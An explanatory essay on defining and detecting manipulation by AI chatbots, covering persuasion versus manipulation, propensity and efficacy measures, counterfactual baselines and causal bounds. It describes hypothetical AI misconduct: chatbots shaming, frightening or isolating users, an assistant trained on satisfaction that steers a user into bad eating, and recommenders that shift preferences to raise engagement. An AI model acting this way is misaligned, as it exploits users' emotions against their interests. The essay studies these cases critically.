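# Defining and detecting psychological manipulation in AI-generated dialogue

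## What manipulation means and how it differs from persuasion

Psychological manipulation is influence that exploits a weakness or an emotion to change what someone believes or does, instead of giving that person good reasons. Salespeople, politicians, parents and partners all do it at times. Chatbots are a newer case, and people now ask them for advice about money, health and relationships. They run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give reasons to study chatbots separately from older media: a chatbot can adjust its approach to what the person has just typed, it can influence the person over a long exchange in steps too small to notice, and there are far too many conversations for humans to review.

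A common working definition is that a chatbot manipulates someone when it exploits fear, shame or desire to get them to do what they would not otherwise have done. This definition sets three conditions: the chatbot exploits the emotion, the person acts, and the person would not have acted that way otherwise. A case can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. A message may exploit a reader's fear without getting them to act. Or the reader may do what the message urges, but would have done it anyway because they had decided to the day before.

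Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, uses almost the same wording in a study of European law: manipulated people do something they "otherwise would not do". He finds the idea in several fields, as when a doctor tricks a patient into a procedure she would have refused, a campaign wins a vote with false information, or a trader buys a share because someone has inflated its price. He warns that the exact definition varies by field and that scholars still dispute it. The comparison with what people would otherwise do is also open to argument. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, instead asks what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions.

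Methods of manipulation vary even more than the definition suggests. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle imagines that Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Reasoning with her has failed, and Irving is unwilling to use force. Noggle lists ten things Irving might do next. For example, he could charm her until she wants to please him, make her feel guilty (a guilt trip), or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (gaslighting). He could also exaggerate the advantages of his option, nag her constantly, or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she refuses (emotional blackmail).

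These tactics have little in common. Gaslighting depends on Tonya not noticing it, but nagging is obvious. The threat to sulk gives her accurate information about her options, unlike exaggeration. Nagging mostly works by wearing her down rather than through fear, shame or desire, which is a reason to read those three emotions in the working definition as examples, not a complete list. Noggle expects disagreement about individual tactics, and he notes that making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulation if her plan is seriously immoral.

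The list also applies fairly well to software. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an early paper on the risks of AI systems that communicate in language, includes cases where a program plays Irving's role. The program suggests that the user's friends would disapprove, makes her doubt her judgment, or threatens to stop talking to her.

Suppose a user tells a subscription app's chatbot that she wants to cancel. A persuasive reply might accurately list what she would lose, such as her saved history and the lower price she signed up at. A manipulative reply might say only that people who quit now usually end up ashamed of themselves. Either reply might keep her subscribed, and either might make her feel worse about leaving. But she can check the items in the persuasive reply and decide whether she cares about them. The manipulative reply gives her nothing useful to weigh, and if it works,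 it does so by making an ordinary cancellation feel like a personal failure.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

Reply A is rational persuasion, which El-Sayed and colleagues define as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Google DeepMind researchers, adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Rational persuasion can involve emotion, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good deliberation uses emotional information where it is relevant. For example, someone deciding whether to move abroad reasons better if she takes into account how much she would miss her family.

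The word "persuasion" on its own causes some confusion. Both of those research teams use it as the broad term and treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as overlapping but not equivalent. The choice matters little as long as "rational persuasion" remains a separate term.

Persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice because one speaker often uses both. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. It makes little sense to label the coach as a whole a persuader or a manipulator, so researchers tend to look for manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics in particular messages, such as a guilt appeal or false urgency.

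Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and it does not require a lie. Sunstein's *Manipulation* gives the example of a seller who advertises an air ticket at "just $199" without mentioning fees that raise the price to $299. The app's chatbot would deceive the user if it falsely told her that she could never reopen her account. El-Sayed et al. and Akbulut et al. both count deception as a type of manipulation. But not all manipulation is deceptive, because peer pressure can move people without giving them false beliefs. Reply B may well be deceptive too if the company doesn't know how former users feel, but a chatbot can shame someone without getting any facts wrong.

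Coercion works through force or the threat of it, as when a thief demands "your money or your life". Sunstein extends the term to an employer who will fire anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays. He observes that coercion is usually transparent, and has to be, because a threat works only if its target understands it.

Covertness (the degree to which a person is unaware of the influence, or of how or why it works) is common in manipulation, but the working definition does not require it. Some other definitions do. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, and Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. Reply B is an awkward case for both definitions because the user can read the shaming sentence and easily guess that a subscription business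 wants her to stay. Noggle raises the same objection with nagging and guilt trips, whose targets generally know what is going on.

Nudging changes how a choice is presented without removing any option, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level. In the app, a nudge might be a cancellation screen with "keep my plan" already ticked. Whether nudging is manipulative is disputed. In Noggle's example, a surgeon tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate because fewer agree to it when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to present the number one way or the other, so deliberately choosing the more encouraging way is not wrong.

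The fact that some influence is inevitable does not make every form of influence acceptable. Noggle illustrates this with a man on a crowded underground train. Some jostling is unavoidable, but that does not entitle him to shove a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The example does not settle which nudges are manipulative, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no consensus has emerged on that question.

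### Harm from the method and harm from the result

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong that a manipulative method does by itself, whether or not it works, because it interferes with a person's ability to make up her own mind. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when the influence succeeds and the person ends up worse off. If the user reads Reply B, feels a moment's discomfort and cancels anyway, there is process harm but no outcome harm beyond that discomfort.

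Outcome harm can also occur without process harm, as it would if Reply A convinced the user to keep a subscription she cannot afford. El-Sayed and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an AI system uses sound arguments to persuade someone to adopt a healthier diet and the person then develops an eating disorder. On their account, rational persuasion never causes process harm and manipulation always does, but either can lead to a bad outcome.

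Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation is always wrong. Suppose Reply B keeps the user subscribed and the app then does her a great deal of good. Many philosophers would still call the shaming a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against the act even if other considerations outweigh it. Noggle gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The manipulation may be justified, but it would have been better to get the answer another way. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book Noggle discusses, disagrees. He counts so many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as soothing a nervous guest, that he does not consider manipulation even typically bad. Sunstein prefers to define manipulation before judging it. That order suits anyone trying to detect it, since a reader can identify a guilt appeal without a theory of what is wrong with guilt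 appeals.

Definitions differ on whether a failed attempt at manipulation counts, sometimes within one company. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which announces Google DeepMind's research, describes harmful manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities "to trick people into making harmful choices". Read literally, that definition excludes a Reply B that fails to sway the user. Akbulut and colleagues, who conducted the research, include such a reply because they hold that manipulation causes process harm whether or not its outcomes are harmful.

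El-Sayed and colleagues go further in separating the message from its effect. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Because these effects need only be likely, the definition can apply to a message that nobody has acted on. The working definition includes the phrase "would not otherwise have done", so it describes manipulation that has succeeded. Both uses are normal English, but evidence of attempted manipulation does not show that the attempt succeeded.

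### How often a model manipulates, and whether it works

Researchers measure the attempt and the success separately. Propensity is how often a model produces manipulative cues under given conditions. Akbulut and colleagues look for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They then calculate

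propensity = (replies containing at least one cue) ÷ (all replies).

Efficacy is how much a conversation changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a baseline, such as reading the same kind of material without a chatbot. It has to be measured separately from propensity. Suppose the subscription app's chatbot shames the user in 300 of its 1,000 replies, a propensity of 30%. To learn its efficacy, the company would have to randomly assign users to the chatbot or a plain cancellation page and compare how many in each group stay. If 20% stay in both groups, the chatbot's efficacy is zero despite its 30% propensity. If 26% stay after the chatbot and 20% after the plain page, the chatbot has had an effect, but the shaming may not be the cause, since the other 700 replies might have contained good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason,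 and they found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or actions.

They use propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is the less exact proxy, because changing someone's mind does not necessarily harm their interests, and researchers cannot ethically set out to cause participants serious harm.

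Propensity also depends heavily on the system prompt, a block of instructions that a company or researcher gives the model before the conversation starts and that the user does not normally see. The app's system prompt might tell the chatbot to be helpful, to keep subscribers from leaving, or to use guilt to keep them from leaving. Giving a model a goal or a set of tactics this way is called steering. We can therefore learn little about a model from a propensity figure without knowing what instructions the model was given.

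Labelling thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge instead. This is a language model that they prompt with definitions of the cues, and often some examples, to label or score another model's output. LLM judges make mistakes, and Akbulut and colleagues checked theirs against labels from human readers.

An LLM judge, like a person reading the same transcript, has only the words to go on. The words are enough to identify the appeal to shame in Reply B, to count how often such appeals occur, and so to estimate propensity and find evidence of process harm. They do not reveal whether the user went on to cancel, what she would have done on a plain cancellation page, or whether staying was bad for her. Efficacy and outcome harm are facts about people, and someone has to go and collect them. (A user may type that she has changed her mind, but that still leaves out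 the comparison.)

Sometimes the words alone are not enough even to judge the method of influence. Reply A counts as rational persuasion only if its list of losses is accurate, which depends on the app's actual terms. To detect deception, *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, gives the scorer documents, scenario facts and other records to treat as true, and compares the chatbot's claims with them. Without such records, a judge could easily mistake a false version of Reply A for rational persuasion, since an invented list can look just like an honest one.

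## Comparing with what the person would otherwise have done

The working definition ends with the condition that the person "would not otherwise have done" what the chatbot got them to do. The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same phrase, "would not have otherwise taken". Checking this condition means comparing what the person did with what they would otherwise have done, and only the first can be observed.

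Some notation makes the comparison easier to follow. Let *m* be the message the user receives, *m*₀ the counterfactual baseline (the situation with which someone compares her actual choice), and Y(*m*) what she does after *m*. In the cancellation example, Y is 1 if she stays subscribed and 0 if she cancels. The condition holds for her when

Y(*m*) ≠ Y(*m*₀).

Reply B says only that people who quit now usually end up ashamed of themselves. The important case for this reply is Y(B) = 1 and Y(*m*₀) = 0, meaning that she stays after reading it but would have cancelled under the baseline.

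*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives such terms a precise meaning. We start with a model of how her decision comes about. We then delete the part that determined which message she got, set the message to *m*₀, leave the rest of the model alone, and work out what she does. Her mood, bank balance and opinion of the app before the message stay as they were. The method works for any *m*₀, so someone still has to choose one.

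### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the user writes to the app on a Monday evening, annoyed after a bad week, gets Reply B and stays. Suppose we also know what she would have done in several other situations, though in practice nobody would know this.

| Baseline | What she would have done | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No message: the app just processes her request | Cancelled | Yes |
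| Neutral information: a plain list of what she would lose and save | Stayed, because she had forgotten about her saved history | No |
| Her earlier state: what she intended when she opened the app | Cancelled | Yes |
| Natural shift: where she would have been by Friday without the chatbot | Subscribed, having cancelled on Monday and rejoined on Wednesday | No |
| Fully informed self: she also knows that she opened the app twice last year | Cancelled | Yes |

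The woman and the message are the same in every row, so the verdict reverses from each row to the next only because the baseline changes.

"No message" is an ambiguous baseline. If nothing had responded to her request, she would still be subscribed, and the condition would fail for everyone who stays. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, raise the same difficulty for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a user sees. Without the recommender, the user might see random posts, posts in date order, or a competitor's selection, or might not use a platform at all.

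A neutral reply is more like a placebo. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure an action's harm against a default action chosen to suit the question. The default might be a placebo for a drug, or standard care for a negligent doctor. Comparing Reply B with a neutral reply separates the effect of the shaming from the effect of getting any answer and being reminded of the facts. Someone still has to decide which facts a neutral reply includes, and that choice can change the result. The user in the table stays only because the list mentions her saved history.

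Her earlier state is an easy baseline to record, since the app can ask what she wants before it replies. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. This baseline counts against Reply A as much as Reply B. It also misses manipulation that keeps people's intentions from changing, such as a stream of shaming messages that stops a loyal subscriber from having second thoughts.

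The natural-shift baseline handles both problems by allowing for how she would have changed anyway. The condition then holds on Tuesday, when she would not have had a subscription, but fails by Friday, when she would have had one anyway.

The fully informed self is close to Tarsney's "semi-ideal" conditions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers a strong version in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, which uses a copy of the person with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. On this version, an AI gives counsel if it pushes the person towards the copy's conclusions, and manipulates her if it pushes her away from them. Byrnes doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result, and wonders whether a person with infinite time would go crazy. The cancellation example shows a simpler problem. If a fully informed user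 would stay, then shaming her into staying counts as counsel, because it pushes her towards the right conclusion.

For finding out what the shaming itself did, the neutral reply is the most useful of the five, and the calculations below use it.

### What an experiment can show

Suppose the company randomly gives users who ask to cancel either a neutral reply or Reply B. After the neutral reply 40% stay, and after Reply B 55% stay. The average effect is 15 percentage points, but the share of users who stayed only because of Reply B may be larger, since some users who would have stayed after the neutral reply may have cancelled because Reply B insulted them.

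There are four kinds of user, and the same results fit very different mixtures of them:

| Share of users who would... | If B drives nobody away | If B drives 20% away | If B drives 40% away |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay after either reply | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| stay only after Reply B | 15% | 35% | 55% |
| stay only after the neutral reply | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| cancel after either reply | 45% | 25% | 5% |

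In every column, 55% stay after Reply B and 40% stay after the neutral reply. The share who stay only because of Reply B is always 15% plus the share it drives away. Reply B can't drive away more than 40%, because only 40% would have stayed in the first place. So the share lies anywhere from 15% to 55%. Tian and Pearl give the general rule:

max(0, P(stay after B) − P(stay after neutral)) ≤ share ≤ min(P(stay after B), P(cancel after neutral)).

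These bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions. A larger experiment would estimate the 40% and the 55% more precisely, but it would not narrow the range between 15% and 55%. The share is exactly 15% only if Reply B drives nobody away. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and it is risky here because an insult could drive some people away.

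Likewise, an average effect of zero doesn't mean that nobody was affected. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes a hypothetical test in which half of users renew with each version of a product. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half the users to renew and the other half not to. In the earlier example, where 20% stayed with or without the chatbot, its efficacy was zero, yet up to 20% of users could have stayed only because of it while an equal number left because of it.

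Richens and colleagues show why this matters with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive. But half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so it fatally harms 10% of patients, while Treatment 1 harms nobody. The average effect is the benefit minus the harm, which is 30 percentage points for both treatments (30 − 0 for Treatment 1 and 40 − 10 for Treatment 2), so two treatments can have the same average effect even when only one of them harms patients.

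More information about the users can narrow the range. Kallus calculates the bounds separately for each recognisable group and then combines them. Suppose half of the app's users are new and half are long-standing. None of the new users stay after the neutral reply and 30% stay after Reply B, while 80% of the long-standing users stay after either. The overall figures are still 40% and 55%. But Reply B can't drive away any new users, since none would have stayed after the neutral reply, and it can drive away at most 20% of the long-standing ones, since only 20% of them leave after it. That is at most 10% of all users, so the range shrinks to between 15% and 25%.

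Another approach is to assume a relationship between each person's two possible responses. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that the widest bounds apply only in extreme situations, and tightens them by limiting the correlation between the two responses. In the original example, if people who would stay after the neutral reply are at least as likely as others to stay after Reply B, the upper bound falls from 55% to 33%. This tighter bound depends on an assumption about pairs of responses that nobody can observe together.

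These figures don't identify which users stayed because of Reply B. Between 15 and 55 of every 55 users who stayed after receiving it did so because of it, so the probability that any one of them did is between 27% and 100%. Even if Reply B drives nobody away and the figure is exactly 27%, the company can't tell which 27% they are, because all 55 have the same record of receiving Reply B and staying. Sending one of these users the neutral reply next week wouldn't show whether Reply B had made her stay, because she would already have read it.

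Courts face a similar problem when they ask whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required the exposure to more than double the risk. Without confounding, an exposure that meets this threshold is more likely than not to have caused a given case. Reply B multiplies the chance of staying by only about 1.4. It may still be more likely than not to have caused this user's decision, but the experiment can't establish that.

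### Why a changed decision is neither enough nor necessary

Even knowing for certain what a person did and what they would otherwise have done would not be enough to identify manipulation, because good advice also changes what people do. If Reply A reminds the user about her saved history and she stays for that reason, she does something she would not otherwise have done. Some researchers cautiously classify all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think this goes too far, because almost any AI system that interacts with people influences them, and is often meant to. For example, a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more has to change the students to be useful.

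Manipulation does not have to change a person's decision, since an attempt can fail. Akbulut and colleagues can count failed attempts because their definition concerns "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason, with no mention of what the person would otherwise do.

An attempt at manipulation can also succeed without changing the outcome. Suppose Reply B shames the user into staying, but her sister, who shares the account, would otherwise have talked her into staying later that evening. She would have stayed under the neutral baseline as well, so Y(B) = Y(*m*₀) and the condition fails, even though shame is what moved her. Richens and colleagues found that the standard counterexamples to comparative definitions of harm have this structure, which was already familiar to philosophers who study causation. They argue that a more detailed causal analysis can handle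 such cases. Here, that would mean tracing how the user reached her decision, which requires much more information than a record of whether she cancelled.

If the outcome is described so finely that staying at eight o'clock out of shame counts as a different action from staying at nine because her sister asked, almost any message makes some difference to it. Even a polite acknowledgement of her request would then meet the condition.

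### Whether the person would endorse the influence

One fix is to call influence manipulative if the person would not endorse it on reflection. This handles the cases above fairly well. The user would probably be glad that Reply A reminded her about her saved history. She would probably resent Reply B once she learned that the company had no idea how former users feel, and she could resent it even if she had cancelled. The fix also allows influence that people ask for, such as when someone tells a recommender to get her to study more mathematics.

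Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest putting such questions to users directly. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll, Chan and colleagues caution that the platform may profit from ignoring the answers, and that it may be unethical to respect some of the wishes people express.

The more serious objection is that manipulation can produce the endorsement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without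 guilt and endorses what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it when she made the request. Byrnes says more bluntly that a brainwashed person is by definition happy, in hindsight, about the brainwashing.

He concludes that the judgment should ideally come beforehand. That rules out the assistant's treatment of Alice, but it also lets the earlier self veto changes that may be for the better. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves only his initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. They illustrate the opposite problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet and would welcome a push, but will hate being one.

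Knowing whether the earlier or later self approves of an influence does not settle which self to trust. In another of their examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, and afterwards he wants it always to show them. Most readers side with the earlier Bob. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. A child who hates piano lessons but later becomes a grateful pianist would be one such story. We favour the earlier Bob because of what we think about conspiracy theories and how people come to believe them.

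Asking what someone would endorse under better conditions, as Tarsney does, helps with ordinary cases, such as the user who resents Reply B after learning the facts. It helps less with someone whose values the system has already changed, because more information may not undo the change. The test works best for a single message to a person whose outlook was formed elsewhere, and worst for a long relationship with a chatbot.

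### Armstrong's argument about explanation

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any definition can cleanly separate manipulation from explanation. In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, he imagines a well-meaning AI that wants to tell a person something important. Since it knows more than she does, it has to simplify. Like a clever manipulator, it leaves out details, including some that are arguably relevant, stresses the points that will help her understand, and plays down those that would confuse her.

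Requiring the AI to tell the truth doesn't separate the two, because it can mislead with true statements, and even with the whole truth if it chooses what order to present it in. Reply A could mislead even if every item on its list is accurate, because it lists what the user would lose and leaves out the money she would save.

Armstrong concludes that the only difference is whether the person understands the situation better at the end. He finds this unsatisfactory because understanding is hard to measure, and because an AI rewarded for producing it is aiming at a particular state of mind in the listener. We would then be judging manipulation by its result, when people usually object to the method.

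Readers of the post raised several objections:

- **A definition may still exist.** One commenter replied that Armstrong had shown only that naive definitions fail. It is much harder to show that no definition could succeed.
- **Teachers aim at understanding too.** Another asked whether a teacher who wants students to understand is manipulating them, and added that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so that telling the two apart requires us to use some of our own values.
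- **Explanation may be easier to define.** The same commenter compared this to computer security, where a list of what to allow is usually safer than a list of what to block. Armstrong agreed that explanation can probably be defined, but was not confident that "explanation with no manipulation" can.

A further reply is that better understanding can lead to worse choices, which makes the problem worse. Suppose someone expects one slot machine to pay 1 on average and a second to pay 2, when the true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. She is too optimistic about both but correctly prefers the second. Now suppose she sees many genuine results from the second machine only. She learns that it pays about 2/3, still believes that the first pays 1, and switches to the worse machine, even though her beliefs are more accurate than before. The app could do the same by telling the user the true faults of a rival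 app without correcting her inflated opinion of its own service.

An AI with no stake in what the listener concludes might avoid the problem. Byrnes finds this idea attractive but doubts it would work for the most valuable uses of AI. He argues that to explain something new and counterintuitive, an AI has to notice where people are confused and care whether they end up understanding.

Armstrong's argument is strongest against the hope of defining manipulation without value judgments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) confirms that researchers still disagree about where legitimate influence ends. The argument is weaker as a reason to give up on detection, since Armstrong himself accepts that extreme manipulation differs from explanation and that developers could ban particular practices. A selective but accurate version of Reply A would be a hard case, but Reply B is not,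 because it neither simplifies nor explains anything.

### Baselines for systems that change what people want

A single reply leaves most of a person's preferences unchanged, but a system she uses every day may change them. If it does, her preferences are no longer a fixed standard for judging what the system does. Most work on this problem concerns recommender systems.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares users' preferences under a recommender with those they would have developed naturally. Ideally, the natural preferences would be those of an "omniscient" user who could see all the content and choose freely. Since no such users exist, the paper uses preferences under a recommender that shows random items instead. A model trained on records of past choices predicts how preferences would develop under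 different recommenders. The method then penalises a recommender if its choices would look poor judged by users' initial preferences or the ones they would have developed naturally.

They tested this on simulated users. A recommender that they trained for long-term engagement, without penalties, pushed users' preferences towards one spot. Its choices scored 7.49 by the preferences that users had at the time, but −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by the natural-shift ones. With the penalties, the recommender lost some engagement, scoring 5.28 by users' preferences at the time, but it scored much higher by their initial preferences (6.21) and the natural-shift ones (4.57). The researchers had designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement, and they caution that real users are more complicated. It is also unclear what the chatbot equivalent of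 random recommendations would be, since random sentences don't make a natural conversation.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world's state "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train the system so that it gets no credit for results it achieves by changing the delicate state. They calculate the credit using the value the delicate state would have had under a baseline. For the baseline, they propose simulating what a trusted policy would have led to, applying a rule for how the state usually develops, or holding the state at its starting value.

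If the app's designers treat the user's feelings about herself as delicate, they would score Reply B as if she felt the way she would have after a neutral reply. Shaming works through those feelings, so it would add nothing to the score. But if they also treat her beliefs about the app as delicate, reminding her about her saved history would add nothing either. Deciding what belongs in the delicate state is therefore much the same problem as deciding which influence is legitimate. Carroll, Chan and colleagues make a similar criticism, and add that natural shifts are not necessarily good, since people may become more polarised without a recommender's influence.

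In a simulated test by Farquhar and colleagues, all three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. None stopped it, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing a system's incentive to change people is enough only if its ordinary behaviour doesn't also change them for the worse.

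Carroll, Foote and colleagues define influence as any difference from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Under the strict standard they propose, influence is acceptable only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider its behaviour at least as good as inaction. Reply B fails if the woman who wrote to cancel would rather the app had just processed her request, even if she might later become grateful for the reply. The standard also protects Bob, but only by ruling out everything except inaction, and it might leave a tutor or therapist with very little to do. The researchers compared this standard with seven others, including initial preferences and natural shifts, and found that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic because people generally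 help one another in acceptable ways without having solved the problem.

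## When an appeal to fear, shame or desire is exploitation

Exploitation means using an emotion, bias or need to move someone in a way that the facts do not justify. We can't identify it from the emotion alone, because the facts sometimes justify an appeal to fear, shame or desire. Someone who smells gas, for example, may stay in the house too long if they feel no fear.

In a 1996 paper that he summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle proposed a standard for judging emotional appeals. Under this standard, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is most relevant to the choice, and emotions should suit the situation, as fear suits a real danger and guilt suits a real wrong. An appeal can also go wrong when the emotion suits the situation but the action the chatbot recommends does nothing to address the situation. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models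 similarly allows emotional appeals only when they are accurate and relevant.

### Fear

Fear pulls attention towards a threat and makes delay feel dangerous. That helps if the threat is real and close, but a frightened person is less likely to check a claim or compare prices.

Suppose a user asks her email provider's chatbot whether she needs its paid security plan. It might reply, "Your password appeared in a data leak last week. Change it today, which is free." Or it might reply, "Someone could be reading your messages right now. Upgrade before it's too late." Both replies are likely to worry her, but the first warns her of a real leak and tells her how to deal with it. The second warns that someone could be reading her messages, though the provider has no evidence of this, and it gives her no reason to think the paid plan would stop them.

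An alarming tone doesn't by itself make an appeal exploitative. "Upgrade before it's too late" would be good advice if an intruder really were in the user's account and the paid plan would lock him out.

A fear can also be about a real risk but out of proportion to it. A chatbot that spends three paragraphs on a one-in-a-million risk gives it more attention than it deserves, even if every sentence is true. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) describes sellers who portray going without life insurance in vivid, unappealing terms, when a more neutral description would leave the buyer freer to weigh the costs.

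In *Manipulation and Influence*, Dunstan (2023) imagines a television preacher who warns that the world is about to end and sells emergency rations, shelters and weapons on the same show. She has done this for ten years and is quite wealthy. The rations would be a sensible purchase if the danger were real, so the case against her depends on whether it is. The world has not ended in those ten years, which is fairly good evidence that her viewers' fear is unwarranted.

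### Shame and guilt

People feel guilt about something they have done and shame about the kind of person they are. A chatbot can use either emotion by presenting the option a person prefers as proof of a fault and the other option as a way to feel better. That person then feels worse about choosing the preferred option, although nothing else about it has changed.

Suppose a donor tells a charity's chatbot that she wants to stop giving £10 a month. An appropriate reply would be, "Your £10 pays for 40 school meals a month. Without it, we will probably serve fewer from June." An exploitative reply would be, "So your morning coffee matters more to you than hungry children." She may feel guilty after reading either, but the first describes a real consequence of her decision, which she can weigh against her other needs for the money. In the second, the chatbot accuses her of a preference she never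 expressed and makes the decision about her character.

Her circumstances also matter. If she has just lost her job, she does nothing wrong by stopping. The sentence about meals is still accurate, but a chatbot that keeps repeating it after she has explained this is appealing to guilt without good reason.

Sunstein gives a harder case. A father wants his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. He points out that he raised the child for years, that it wasn't always a lot of fun, and that he may not live much longer. His age is a good reason to visit soon. It is less clear that the child owes him a visit because raising a child wasn't always fun. One sentence can therefore contain both a fitting appeal and an exploitative one. A chatbot that appealed to its year of answering a user's questions would have a much weaker case, since a subscriber has already paid for the answers.

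### Desire, approval and company

Desire draws attention to a reward and away from its price. Suppose a user tells a language app that she wants to talk to her grandmother in Polish. The app's chatbot could reply, "The paid course has 40 conversation lessons, and the free one has five," or "Imagine your grandmother crying with joy when you call. Go premium today." Wanting to make her grandmother happy is fine, and her grandmother may well react that way. But the second reply only associates the paid course with that happiness, without giving her any reason to think the course would help her hold the conversation.

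Advertisers constantly appeal to fear, shame and desire, and some of these appeals are worse than others. Sunstein discusses a scene from the television series *Mad Men* in which an advertising executive sells a slide projector by talking about nostalgia and childhood. He considers this kind of association modest and relatively benign. People use slide projectors to show family photographs, so the product has a real link to those feelings. The link is weaker in another of his examples, an advertisement in which an attractive couple step out of a new car on their way to a glamorous party.

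When a speaker appeals to someone's desire for approval or company, the reward on offer is often a relationship with the speaker. Suppose a lonely user asks a companion chatbot whether to go to choir practice or stay in and chat. It could reply, "You said you miss singing with other people, and practice starts at seven," or "They hardly know you. Stay here with someone who really gets you." Both replies appeal to her wish for company. The choir is a reasonable way for her to find it, but the second reply discourages her from going, even though the chatbot has no evidence that the singers would be unfriendly.

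For these pairs, it works well to check whether the emotion and the recommended action fit the facts. But philosophers disagree about whether poor fit is what makes influence manipulative, and their rival theories can also be used to test the same replies.

### Bypassing reason

According to one group of theories, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". For Sunstein, influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation.

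On a strict reading, manipulation must completely bypass a person's capacity to deliberate. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as well as people imagine, because a message that flashed past too quickly to notice would make viewers buy a drink without any thought. Chatbots offer few parallels, since users have to read the replies. Noggle points out that none of the ten tactics Irving uses on Tonya completely bypasses her capacity to deliberate, so the strict reading excludes nearly everything that people ordinarily call manipulation.

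A looser reading counts any influence that works by something other than reasons, which is too broad. Graphic smoking warnings are the standard example. A photograph of a diseased lung on the packet tells a smoker who already knows the risks nothing new. It works through fear and disgust, so the looser reading counts it as manipulative, but many people would disagree. The looser reading would also cover dressing up for a job interview, which shows very little about how someone usually looks.

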